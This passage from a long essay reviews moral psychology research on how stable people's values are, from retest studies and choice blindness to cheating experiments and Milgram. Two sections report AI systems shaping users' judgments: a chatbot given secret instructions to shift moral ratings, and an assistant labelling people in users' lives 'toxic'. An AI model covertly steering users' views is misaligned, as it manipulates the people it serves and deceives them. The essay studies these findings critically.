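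Keswani and colleagues have somewhat better evidence of shifting weights, since their models of the same person agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were, which chance alone would not produce. Some participants relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They may have been working out what they really thought, or getting tired and looking for a shortcut. The researchers admit that they cannot tell which from a record of people's choices.

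The appearance view could also explain the contrast, because one answer looks better than the other when nearly everyone agrees, but not when people are divided. But the participants answered online with nobody to impress, and the audience was the same each time. An experiment that varied who would see the answers would be a much better test.

### How much of this is measurement error

Some of the change may lie in the surveys rather than in the people. If Ruth's opinion stays the same but she ticks 5 one week and 6 the next, the difference is measurement error. When error is random and underlying opinions do not change, the expected correlation between two rounds is

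r = T / (T + E)

where T is how much people's opinions really vary and E is how much variation the error adds. A correlation of 0.66 is what we would see if no opinion had changed and about a third of the variation in ratings came from error. That is not absurd for single questions about imaginary trolleys, which people may not take very seriously.

The kidney studies suggest that simple slips, such as misreading the question or pressing the wrong button, are rare, at least among people who pass attention checks. Slips would affect clear pairs as well as hard ones, but people chose their usual patient 99 per cent of the time on the clear pairs. The error would therefore have to come from how people weigh the considerations, with each seeming a little more or less important from one day to the next.

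It is debatable whether that should count as error. A defender of stable values will say that Ruth has a settled opinion about the two patients but reports it imperfectly. On the compromise view, she leans towards A on Monday and B on Thursday, and there is no further fact about which patient she really favours. Retests can't show which account is right, because both predict the same answers. On either account, asking once about a close call is a poor way to find out what somebody thinks.

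### General values over weeks and years

It is natural to expect general values to be steadier than verdicts on cases. Ruth might waver over a particular meal and never waver over whether cruelty is bad. One way to check is with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they agree with general moral statements about five areas of morality. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report the correlations that two teams, led by Jesse Graham and Oliver Curry, found when they gave people the questionnaire twice:

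| Area | Graham and colleagues | Curry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fairness | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Loyalty | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Authority | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Purity | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Some of these figures are higher than the 0.66 for dilemmas and some are lower. Each also combines answers to several statements, which should cancel out some of the error in any single answer. So there is little sign that, over short periods, people are much steadier about general moral statements than about cases, although the studies used different scales and gaps between rounds.

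The better evidence for lasting values comes from studies that follow people for longer. *Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood* reviewed research on 25 samples of adults who had reported their values on Schwartz's scheme at least twice. It found moderate to high rank-order stability, the degree to which people keep their places relative to one another. For example, someone who cared more than most about tradition usually still did at a later survey. Average changes were small and rarely matched what theory predicted.

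This held even when people went through potentially life-changing transitions, which is a problem for the compromise view. If Ruth's values depend on the influences around her, a new career or a new country should alter them. But some people choose changes that suit the values they already have. A vegetarian who goes to work for an animal charity, for example, faces little pressure to change her values. The review also mentions preliminary experiments in which interventions changed people's values.

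Teenagers' values are less stable. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using a newer version of Schwartz's list with 19 values. Over the three years, rank-order correlations ranged from 0.30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to 0.56 for obeying rules. A student's rank at 15 therefore accounted for between 9 and 31 per cent of the differences between students at 18. This fits the suggestion, from research on value incoherence, that young people try out values before settling on some.

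### What a correlation can hide

Rank-order stability has a serious limitation as a measure of whether values last. Suppose that Ruth and two friends rate how much animal suffering matters to them on a scale from 1 to 9, and do so again ten years later:

| | First rating | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9 | 6 |
| First friend | 7 | 4 |
| Second friend | 5 | 2 |

The correlation is 1 because all three have kept their places, even though Ruth cares much less than she did and one friend has almost stopped caring. If a war, a recession or a new religion moved everybody in the same direction, rank-order stability would not show the change.

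A similar but smaller change happened among the teenagers. Vecchione and colleagues found that over the three years, dominating others and protecting nature became more important to them relative to other values, while kindness to people close to them, excitement and pleasure became less important. The correlations alone would not show these changes.

Researchers also compared each student's earlier and later rankings of the 19 values. The average correlation was 0.66, but it fell to 0.45 when they looked only at how each student differed from the typical one. Part of the apparent stability in a person's ranking therefore comes from the ranking that most people share.

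A correlation can also make people look less stable than they are. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the dilemma about killing a patient for his organs had the fewest crossings (8 per cent) but one of the lower correlations (0.61). The footbridge dilemma had more crossings (10 per cent) but a higher correlation (0.72). Most people probably gave similar answers about the organs, so even small changes were enough to alter their rank order. Any claim that values are stable therefore needs at least two figures, one for how well people keep their rank order and one for how far the group's answers have shifted overall.

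### Defending an opinion one never gave

The researchers so far mostly left people alone between questions, but others have tried to interfere with the answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). Some people rated general principles, while others rated statements about current issues in Sweden, such as whether it was deplorable to hide immigrants whom the government had ordered to leave.

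The experimenters then asked each person to turn back to the first page, read three answers aloud and explain them. They had prepared the clipboard so that when the page was turned, a slip of paper with the original statements stuck to the back of the clipboard. The slip had covered another version of the statements, in which two of the three had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that hiding immigrants was deplorable now seemed to have agreed that it was commendable.

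Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. 69 per cent accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Three independent raters assessed what participants said without knowing their original answers. Based on these ratings, 53 per cent of participants argued unmistakably against their own earlier opinion at least once. People with more extreme opinions caught more of the reversals, but even when the original answer was 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, participants missed nearly a third. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals.

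Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, say that researchers have found it in various domains, and that people sometimes like the swapped option more when asked immediately afterwards. Hall and colleagues did not test whether anyone kept their new moral opinion.

A fairly ordinary explanation is that people who see their own mark next to a statement usually assume they meant it, and most people can think of something to say for either side of a debate about surveillance or immigration. The participants may have been wrong about what they had said without losing any value they held. Still, the experiment shows that a fluent defence of a moral opinion is poor evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier. We would expect this if, as Kurzban argues, the part of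 the mind that explains our conduct resembles a press secretary. It is also a reason to be careful with studies that ask people why they changed their minds.

### Five minutes with a chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, used a chatbot to try to change people's moral judgments. Their 53 participants, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral various acts were from 1 to 9. The acts included a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. After each rating, the participant talked to the chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot had secret instructions to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. In the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether cats are better than dogs. Forty-seven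 participants rated the acts again two weeks later.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

A shift of more than a point after five minutes is large, and it had not faded after two weeks. But the design makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from persuasion. Because of regression to the mean, a person who gives an unusually high rating on one day will tend to give a more ordinary one on another. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would tend to move without persuasion. The average change after the harmless chats would not show this effect, because falls in high ratings and rises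 in low ones would cancel out.

The researchers dealt with this by looking separately at high and low ratings in the harmless chats. Neither group moved noticeably during the five minutes, so the immediate effect of the persuasion is probably real. But over the next two weeks, the high ratings in the harmless chats fell on their own, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were. Teng and colleagues count this as evidence that the persuasion lasted. It also means the gap between persuaded and unpersuaded ratings narrowed, so the lasting effect on leniency may be smaller than the table suggests.

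The chatbot also never argued for a more extreme rating when a person's rating was already extreme. Perhaps any discussion of a case makes people more moderate about it, whichever side the other speaker takes. To rule this out, researchers would need a chatbot that discussed the same acts neutrally, and another that argued for harsher views with people who were already harsh.

It is also doubtful that anybody's values changed, despite the paper's title. Participants changed their verdicts on particular acts, which the researchers had chosen from those an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale without much confidence. These acts are more like the hard kidney pairs than the clear ones. Participants' views of how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved hardly moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Those views probably would have moved if participants had come to care more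 or less about fairness or cruelty.

Defenders of stable values can add that the chatbot offered reasons. It was instructed to raise considerations such as foreseeable harm or the pressure someone was under, and a person who had overlooked these might sensibly revise her verdict. On the compromise view, the same result shows answers moving when a new influence arrives. If bad arguments from the chatbot worked just as well, that would favor the compromise view.

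The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had so few participants, mostly students. Teng and colleagues cite related research from 2025 and 2026. In one study, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponents. In another, biased AI writing assistants shifted people's attitudes to social issues even when the researchers had warned people about the bias. These findings make the result more believable, but they concern political and social opinions rather than judgements of wrongdoing.

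Some people ask chatbots to make moral judgments for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, moral judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the assistant called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and recommended what to do about the relationship. The study measured only the potential for distortion, so it cannot show whether users' judgments changed or for how long. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so at least some seem to have welcomed the help.

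## What temptation and social pressure do to moral conduct

People can easily say in a survey that lying is wrong. Their values are harder to follow when a lie would earn them money, or when someone in authority tells them to do something they think is wrong. Researchers have studied temptation by paying people based on reports that nobody can check, and social pressure by instructing people to hurt someone.

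### How researchers measure cheating

In a die-roll task, participants roll a die in private and report the number. They earn more for higher numbers, for example 1 dollar for a one and 6 dollars for a six. In a coin-flip task, they win a prize only if they report a particular side of the coin. As with Batson's coin, researchers can only estimate how much a whole group cheated, by comparing its reports with what chance would produce, such as an average roll of about 3.5.

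In the matrix task, participants get a sheet of grids, each containing 12 numbers, and look for the two numbers in each grid that add up to exactly 10, such as 3.81 and 6.19. When time runs out, they count their own solutions and claim money for each one. Researchers compare these claims with the scores of another group, whose sheets the researchers check. In some versions, a hidden code lets researchers match each participant's sheet to their claim. Some false claims are honest mistakes, because people miscount or wrongly think they have found a pair.

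### How many people cheat, and by how much

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) pools 90 studies in which more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries reported the results of die rolls, coin flips and similar draws. It scores each report from −1 for the lowest-paying to +1 for the highest, with 0 for what honest people would earn on average. The average score was 0.234, so participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top report paid a dollar and the bottom one nothing, honest people would average 50 cents, people who always claimed the top payoff would get a dollar, and the participants in these studies would average 62 cents.

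A score like this can't show whether a few people lied a lot or many lied a little. In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig therefore also estimated how many people lied. They combined 565 experiments. Some used a sender–receiver game, in which one player knows which of two options pays a stranger more and can gain by recommending the other.

| Task | Share of people who lied | Share of the possible gain they took |
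|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | 30% | 31% |
| Die roll | 52% | 30% |
| Matrix | 48% | 17% |

Researchers estimate the share of liars in die-roll tasks from how many people report a one, the lowest roll. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a one, so anyone who reports it probably rolled it. If 8 per cent of a group report a one when a fair die would produce 17 per cent, about half of those who rolled a one must have lied. This is an upper estimate for the whole group, because people who roll a one have the most to gain from lying.

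Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough estimate of how much liars took of what was available to them. It was a little under 60 per cent in die-roll tasks and about 35 per cent in matrix tasks. Gerlach and colleagues think people avoid claims that nobody would believe. Any number on a die is as likely as any other, but in 91 per cent of the matrix experiments no participant solved every grid, so a perfect score would look suspicious.

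These averages are imprecise. Gerlach and colleagues found signs that researchers had published striking results more readily than dull ones. Data Colada, a blog by behavioural scientists, goes further and argues that even studies of private coin flips differ too much to combine meaningfully. It is probably safe to say that a large minority of people, and sometimes about half, will lie for a little money when nobody can catch them, and that most of these liars claim less than the maximum when the task allows it.

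More surprisingly, bigger rewards seem to matter little. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues pooled, the possible gain ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and each extra dollar changed the average score by at most 0.005. But Gerlach and colleagues, who included more kinds of task, found that the size of the reward was associated with cheating. We can't infer from either result what people would do for a year's salary.

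### Why liars stop short

People hold back from lying because they think it is wrong, on the stable-values view, or because they don't want to look like liars, even to an experimenter who can't check, on the appearance view. Abeler and colleagues tried to separate these motives in new experiments with more than 1,600 people.

In one experiment, participants drew from an urn and earned more if they reported the better of two outcomes. When the researchers raised the chance of the better outcome from 10 to 60 per cent, the share of people who lied to claim it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A person who objects only to lying should not care about this chance, because the lie is the same either way. But a liar looks less suspicious when the better outcome is common. Suppose that 100 people draw and 22 per cent of those with the worse outcome lie. If the chance of the better outcome is 10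 per cent, about 20 of the 30 people who claim it are liars, compared with about 9 of 69 if the chance is 60 per cent.

Participants also lied less when they made their draw on a computer that recorded the outcome, although the researchers had made sure that nobody could link it to their names. This again suggests that people care about looking honest. But the researchers' model predicts that people who cared only about looking honest would often all give the same report, and this never happened in the 90 studies. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fit all the evidence, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest.

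This result is evidence against any version of the appearance view in which people care only about what others think. It is weaker evidence against the version in which people also want to look good to themselves, because the researchers' "wish to be honest" could include a wish to think of oneself as honest.

### The Ten Commandments experiment

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed a theory of this last kind, which they called self-concept maintenance. They argued that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Claiming one extra grid is easy to excuse, but someone who claims ten would have to admit to herself that she is a cheat.

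The theory predicts that people will cheat less when they are thinking about morality. Mazar and colleagues asked 229 people to write down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read at school, and then gave them the matrix task. Some handed in their grids, while others kept theirs and reported their own scores, which allowed them to cheat. Those who could cheat claimed an average of 4.22 solutions after listing books but 2.77 after listing commandments. Those who handed in their grids solved about three in either case, so trying to remember the commandments apparently eliminated cheating.

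Ten years later, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). The original researchers provided the materials and approved the plan. In the main analysis, which covered 4,674 students at 19 of the laboratories, people who could cheat claimed 0.11 more solutions after listing the commandments than after listing books. This difference was in the opposite direction to the original result and small enough to be due to chance. More religious samples did not respond differently. FORRT's *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, an entry in the atlas of replications mentioned earlier, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

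The implications for the theory are less clear, because there may have been hardly any cheating for the commandments to reduce. After listing books, students who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more solutions than students who could not, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap grew to 0.56 when the researchers checked the answers of the students who could not cheat instead of relying on their claims, but this check may have missed grids that students solved without circling the numbers. On that measure, apparent cheating was larger after the commandments (0.83), which does not support the theory. The incentive to cheat was also weak, since only two randomly chosen participants in each study would receive any money.

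Verschuere and colleagues therefore showed that this reminder does not work in this task, but people may still care about their own opinion of themselves. The tendency to tell small lies rather than large ones fits the theory well, though it also fits a simple fear of looking dishonest.

### Fraud and unreliable findings

Some well-known findings in this field were based on fabricated data. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Mazar, Francesca Gino, Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. In 2020, all five co-wrote a paper reporting that the effect had failed to replicate. In 2021, the bloggers who had criticised the meta-analysis showed that somebody had fabricated the data in one of the 2012 experiments, which concerned the mileage that drivers reported to an insurance company. The journal retracted the 2012 paper. Ariely, who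 had supplied the data, denied fabricating them.

In 2023, the bloggers presented evidence that someone had also tampered with data in a second experiment from that paper and in other papers Gino co-wrote. *Psychological Science* retracted two of those other papers, one on whether cheating makes people more creative and one on whether being inauthentic makes them feel immoral. Harvard concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct and revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies any wrongdoing.

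The problem is wider than fraud. *The untrustworthy evidence in dishonesty research* (Bartoš, 2024) examined 286 statistical tests from 99 of the articles that Gerlach and colleagues had reviewed, and estimated that only about 38 per cent of the significant results would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. Of the 61 articles that reported more than one test, 11 had results too consistent to be plausible. Many unsuccessful studies were probably never published.

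These findings mainly cast doubt on claims about what makes people cheat more or less, such as signatures, reminders and moods. The observation that many people lie, and that most of them lie moderately, is better supported because dozens of teams have made it independently. The averages are therefore some guide to whether Ruth would pad an expenses claim, but there is more reason to doubt advice about how to stop her.

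### Lost wallets

Honesty looks rather different when a lie would harm someone else. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn, Michel Maréchal and colleagues reported handing in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets in 355 cities in 40 countries. At a bank, hotel, museum or police station, a research assistant would tell the person at the counter that he had found the wallet on the street, hand it over and leave. The wallets were transparent and contained a key, a shopping list and business cards with an email address. Some also held the equivalent of about 13 dollars.

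The researchers recorded whether anyone contacted the owner. On average, 40 per cent of recipients did so when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent when it did. The money made people more honest in 38 of the 40 countries, although both economists and members of the public had predicted the opposite. The researchers then tried about 94 dollars in Britain, Poland and the United States:

| Contents | Share of recipients who contacted the owner |
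|---|---|
| No money | 46% |
| About 13 dollars | 61% |
| About 94 dollars | 72% |

These figures rose even though the temptation did too, so honesty depends on more than the strength of the temptation. Cohn and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that people cared about the owner, which would explain why they were also more likely to get in touch when the wallet contained a key, which was of no use to anyone else. The second is that they did not want to see themselves as thieves, which is harder to avoid when keeping 94 dollars than when failing to return a shopping list. This second reason is very close to self-concept maintenance.

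Fear of punishment could also explain some of this, because the recipients were at work and a stranger had seen them take the wallet, though the researchers found that security cameras and the presence of other people did not account for the effect. Emailing the owner is also an imperfect sign of honesty. When another team repeated the study in China and went back for the wallets, most recipients had kept them safe, though far fewer had written to the owner. Some of the people whom Cohn and colleagues counted as dishonest were therefore probably just unhelpful, or waiting for the owner to turn up.

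The results fit the stable-values view if people care more about not harming others than about telling the truth to an experimenter who pays them from a research budget. Many people who would report a four as a five would be ashamed to take a stranger's money. The value they hold would then be narrower than "honesty".

### Milgram's experiments

People who are tempted stand to gain something by acting against their values. But in the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in 1961 and 1962, participants had nothing to gain by obeying, since they could keep their payment either way.

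Each participant arrived with another man, actually an actor, for what they thought was a study of memory. A rigged draw made the participant the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and told the teacher to give him an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The 30 switches ran from 15 to 450 volts, with labels that included "Danger: Severe Shock", but the learner received no shocks.

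In the first version, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 volts and stopped answering soon afterwards. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter replied with up to four prompts, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the experiment ended. Of the 40 men who played the teacher, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists Milgram had asked to predict the result expected about one person in a thousand to go that far.

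Milgram then varied the situation. These are some of the results from his *Obedience to Authority* (1974):

| Condition | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else works the switches while the participant helps | 92.5% |
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must hold the learner's hand on a metal plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives orders by telephone | about 21% |
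| A man who is not a scientist gives the orders | 20% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 2.5% |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to stop | 0% |

Most conditions had 40 participants and some had 20, so small differences between conditions mean little. Alex Haslam and colleagues later combined 21 of Milgram's conditions and found that 43.6 per cent of 740 participants had gone to the end. The famous figure of 65 per cent is well above that average, and the range across conditions is more informative than any single number.

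The participants who chose their own shock level almost never gave strong shocks, so the others can't have secretly wanted to hurt someone. Many of those who obeyed sweated, trembled or argued. The telephone condition is stronger evidence that participants cared about the learner. When nobody was watching, some told the experimenter they were raising the voltage but kept giving the weakest shock. Their lying also shows how much they wanted to avoid a confrontation.

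The gradual increase may have made it harder to stop. Someone who has just given 135 volts has little reason to see 150 as completely different. But Dominic Packer (2008) reanalysed Milgram's data and found that people were most likely to stop at 150 volts. In the versions with spoken protests, this was when the learner first demanded to be let out. The finding fits Ainslie's claim that people keep to rules more easily when a clear line separates keeping them from breaking them. The learner's demand provided such a line, and participants who crossed it usually went on to the end.

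No ethics committee would now approve Milgram's whole procedure, so later researchers have mostly stopped at 150 volts. Jerry Burger (2009) found that 70 per cent of 40 carefully screened Americans were ready to go beyond that point, compared with 82.5 per cent in Milgram's most similar condition. In Milgram's studies, 79 per cent of those who passed 150 volts went to 450. If that still held, about 55 per cent of Burger's participants would have gone to the end. Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) used a shorter series of switches in Poland, and 72 of their 80 participants pressed the last one. Both results suggest that people have not become much more defiant since the 1960s, but neither study directly measured how many would still give the strongest shock.

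### Whether the participants were obeying

Milgram thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and stop feeling responsible for what they do. This explains why participants resisted more when the experimenter left the room, but not why so many argued with him.

Haslam and Stephen Reicher have argued instead that participants continued because they believed in the scientific project and thought they were helping it. They point out that the prompts that worked best appealed to the needs of the experiment, while the fourth, the only plain order, worked worst. In Burger's study, nobody who heard it continued. However, only people who had already refused three times heard it, so they were the most determined to stop. To avoid this problem, Haslam, Reicher and Megan Birney (2014) gave different people different prompts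 during an unpleasant online task that involved attaching insulting words to pictures of increasingly likeable groups. Appeals to science kept people going for longer than orders did. The result supports their theory, although the task was much milder than giving someone electric shocks.

The original participants' own explanations give less support to the idea that people obeyed because they valued the science. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz (2017) listened to 91 recorded interviews held minutes after the sessions. Those who had obeyed rarely cited the value of science as a reason. They more often gave other reasons, such as following instructions or not thinking the learner was really being harmed.

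If Milgram's participants doubted that the shocks were real, his experiments show much less about morality. In a questionnaire he later sent out, 56 per cent of participants said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks, and another 24 per cent said they had thought he probably was. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the unpublished records and found that those who believed it most firmly were more likely to have stopped, so some of the obedience must have come from people who suspected a trick. But a person who has just given what could have been a fatal shock has a strong reason to decide afterwards that he never believed in it.

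To test whether people obey only when they doubt that the shocks are real, Charles Sheridan and Richard King (1972) had 26 students give real shocks to a puppy. The students could see it jump and hear it yelp, yet 20 of them went to the highest level, including all 13 women. The study was small, and people may find it easier to hurt a dog than a person, but the result still makes it hard to believe that obedience depends on thinking nobody is suffering.

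Trust in the experimenter, belief in science, private doubts and awkwardness probably all contributed to obedience, in different proportions for different people. The best cases for the stable-values view are the participants who believed the shocks were real, objected and carried on. They look like Davidson's weak-willed agents, since they seem to have thought they should stop. Those who trusted a Yale scientist to keep the learner safe made a factual mistake, and their values may have been intact. The compromise view better explains the table of conditions, in which small changes in distance and in who else was present raised or lowered obedience. However, its defenders did not predict the size of those changes, and the psychiatrists Milgram asked to predict the results did even worse.

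### What people say they would do

The psychiatrists' mistake raises a doubt about much of moral psychology, which relies on imaginary cases. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) let participants keep money, but the more they kept, the stronger the painful electric shocks another person received. Participants who were asked about this choice in the abstract said they would spare the other person far more than people did when the money and the shocks seemed real. But when the researchers described the hypothetical choice in more detail, including exactly how much money was at stake, answers moved closer to real behaviour. People who say they would be kind may therefore be thinking about the victim and overlooking the money.

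Dries Bostyn and colleagues (2018) staged a real version of the trolley problem with mice. They showed participants two cages and told them that a machine was about to give a very painful shock to the five mice in one of them. If participants pressed a button, it would shock the single mouse in the other cage instead. No mouse received a shock. Of those who faced the cages, 16 per cent did not press the button, while 34 per cent of those who only imagined the situation said they would not press it. Participants' answers to a set of standard dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

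So real choices are sometimes more selfish than imagined ones, but not always. FeldmanHall's participants behaved worse than people said they would, while Bostyn's were more willing than people said they would be to harm one animal to save five, which many philosophers would call an improvement. It would be a mistake to assume that a person's answers to dilemmas show her true values and that her behaviour falls short of them, because she may not know what she will care about until she faces the real choice.

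To study morality outside the laboratory, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2014) messaged 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada on their phones five times a day for three days. Each message asked whether they had done, received, seen or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. People reported such an act in about 29 per cent of more than 13,000 replies. Religious and non-religious people reported doing moral and immoral things about equally often.

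Participants mentioned their own good deeds more often than their own bad ones, but heard about other people's bad deeds more often than their good ones. This suggests that they noticed and passed on information selectively, since they can't all have been better than their neighbours. The diaries are therefore a poor guide to how often people break their values, but they are a useful reminder that moral conduct mostly consists of small acts done under little pressure, such as giving someone directions or telling a minor lie.

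### Whether anyone has a character

The philosophers Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in *Lack of Character* (2002), used experiments like Milgram's to argue that we should doubt whether people have broad traits such as honesty or compassion. They reasoned that such traits should show in many different situations, but trivial features of the situation often make more difference than anything we know about the person. This position is called situationism.

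John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) asked 40 students at a theological seminary to walk to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those on schedule and 10 per cent of those who were late. Whether the talk was about the parable of the Good Samaritan made no clear difference, though with so few students the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

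In a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 14 of 16 people who had just found a coin in a telephone booth helped a woman pick up her dropped papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results, so the study should carry little weight now.

Doris accepts that people have some stable dispositions, but these are "local" traits, such as being honest in exams or brave at sea. The best evidence for his view comes from the 1920s, decades before Milgram, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal small sums. The correlation between a child's honesty in one situation and in another averaged only 0.23.

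A correlation of 0.23 is weak. If half of the children cheat in each situation, about 62 per cent of those who cheat in one will cheat in another, compared with about 38 per cent of those who don't cheat in the first. A teacher who assumed that a girl caught copying would also steal would be wrong more than a third of the time.

Psychologists who defend traits answer that one act is a bad measure of anything. A single exam question also says little about how much mathematics someone knows, but a hundred questions say a lot. If honesty in any situation depends partly on a lasting tendency and partly on things peculiar to that situation, the peculiarities should cancel out in an average. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the expected correlation between two averages, each over n situations, when the correlation between single situations is r:

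R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.23 and n = 9, this is 2.07 divided by 2.84, or 0.73. If scores follow a bell curve and we split the children into a more honest and a less honest half using nine situations, then again using nine new ones, about 76 per cent would end up in the same half both times. With one situation each time, about 57 per cent would.

This reply is right as far as it goes. It shows that a correlation of 0.23 is compatible with large and lasting differences in how honest people are overall. It does much less for anyone who wants to know what a person will do next:

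| Situations observed | Correlation with an average over as many new situations | Correlation with one new situation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 25 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.48 |

However long we watch children, their average conduct will account for at most 23 per cent of the differences in how they behave in the next situation. Doris accepts the calculation but thinks an average doesn't capture what people mean by a virtue. Nobody would call a treasurer honest if she stole from one of the nine accounts she manages, even though her average would be excellent.

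The formula also assumes that the situations are similar. Hartshorne and May's situations mostly took place at school, so the average across them is better evidence of honesty at school than of honesty in marriage or business. A lasting average also doesn't have to come from a value. Some children may have cheated less because they were good at the tests or afraid of getting caught.

Situationists tend to exaggerate the power of situations, though. David Funder and Daniel Ozer (1983) converted the effects in several classic experiments into correlations to compare them with those for traits. The correlations were around 0.4 for how close the victim was in Milgram's studies and for how hurried the seminary students were. A person's average behavior over nine situations predicts their behavior in a new one about as well. Knowing the situation and knowing the person both help, but neither helps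 enormously. Ralph Hertwig, quoted in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying*, similarly concludes that dishonesty depends on how people and conditions interact and is not simply an individual characteristic.

Another reply is that researchers and participants may disagree about which situations call for the same trait. A boy who copies an answer to help his team but refuses to take a coin may think that only taking the coin would be dishonest. His conduct is then consistent by his own standards, though not by Hartshorne and May's. This makes his conduct easier to understand, but we can't predict it from his valuing "honesty" unless we know what he thinks honesty requires.

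This evidence is consistent with the stable-values view if the view claims only that people have lasting standards, because people can hold a standard without regularly meeting it. The seminary students who were late may have valued compassion as much as those with time to spare. But the claim that Ruth's values guide her actions needs evidence about behavior averaged over many occasions. That evidence suggests that over a year of dinners she will probably eat less factory-farmed meat than someone who doesn't share her values, and that what she eats this Friday will depend a good deal on who is cooking.

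## What happens to a value after it has been broken

On Saturday morning, Ruth could try to make up for having eaten the chicken, for example by giving money to an animal charity or refusing meat for the rest of the month. She could excuse it by telling herself that refusing would have hurt the host. She could forget it, or remember a smaller helping than she ate. Or she could lower her standard and decide that chickens matter less than she used to think.

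The stable-values view predicts mostly repair, with some excuses. The compromise view predicts recovery from a small lapse, but a large one may leave a lasting lower standard, as in the cusp model. The appearance view predicts excuses and forgetting, with repair mainly if Ruth's friends find out.

### Cognitive dissonance

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957) gives the best-known reason to expect people to lower their standards. Festinger argued that people find inconsistent thoughts unpleasant, so they try to remove the inconsistency. Ruth can't undo the meal, but she can remove the inconsistency by changing her opinion of it.

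In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do very dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either 1 dollar or 20 dollars to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. An interviewer later asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. Those who got 20 dollars gave an average rating of −0.05, and those who got 1 dollar gave 1.35. Festinger argued that 20 dollars was a good enough reason to lie, while the students who got 1 dollar had no such reason and so persuaded themselves that they had more or less told the truth.

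Later researchers usually varied how free people felt instead of how much they earned. In this version of the experiment, which psychologists call induced compliance, the steps are:

1. Students say how far they agree with an unpopular policy, such as higher tuition fees.
2. A week or more later, an experimenter asks them to write arguments for the policy, supposedly for a university committee.
3. The experimenter reminds some students that they are free to refuse, and simply tells the others to begin.
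4. After writing, everyone rates the policy again.

The theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse will change their opinions more than students who didn't, because the second group can blame the experimenter for what they wrote. In 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large difference of 2.4 standard deviations, but they had only ten people in each group.

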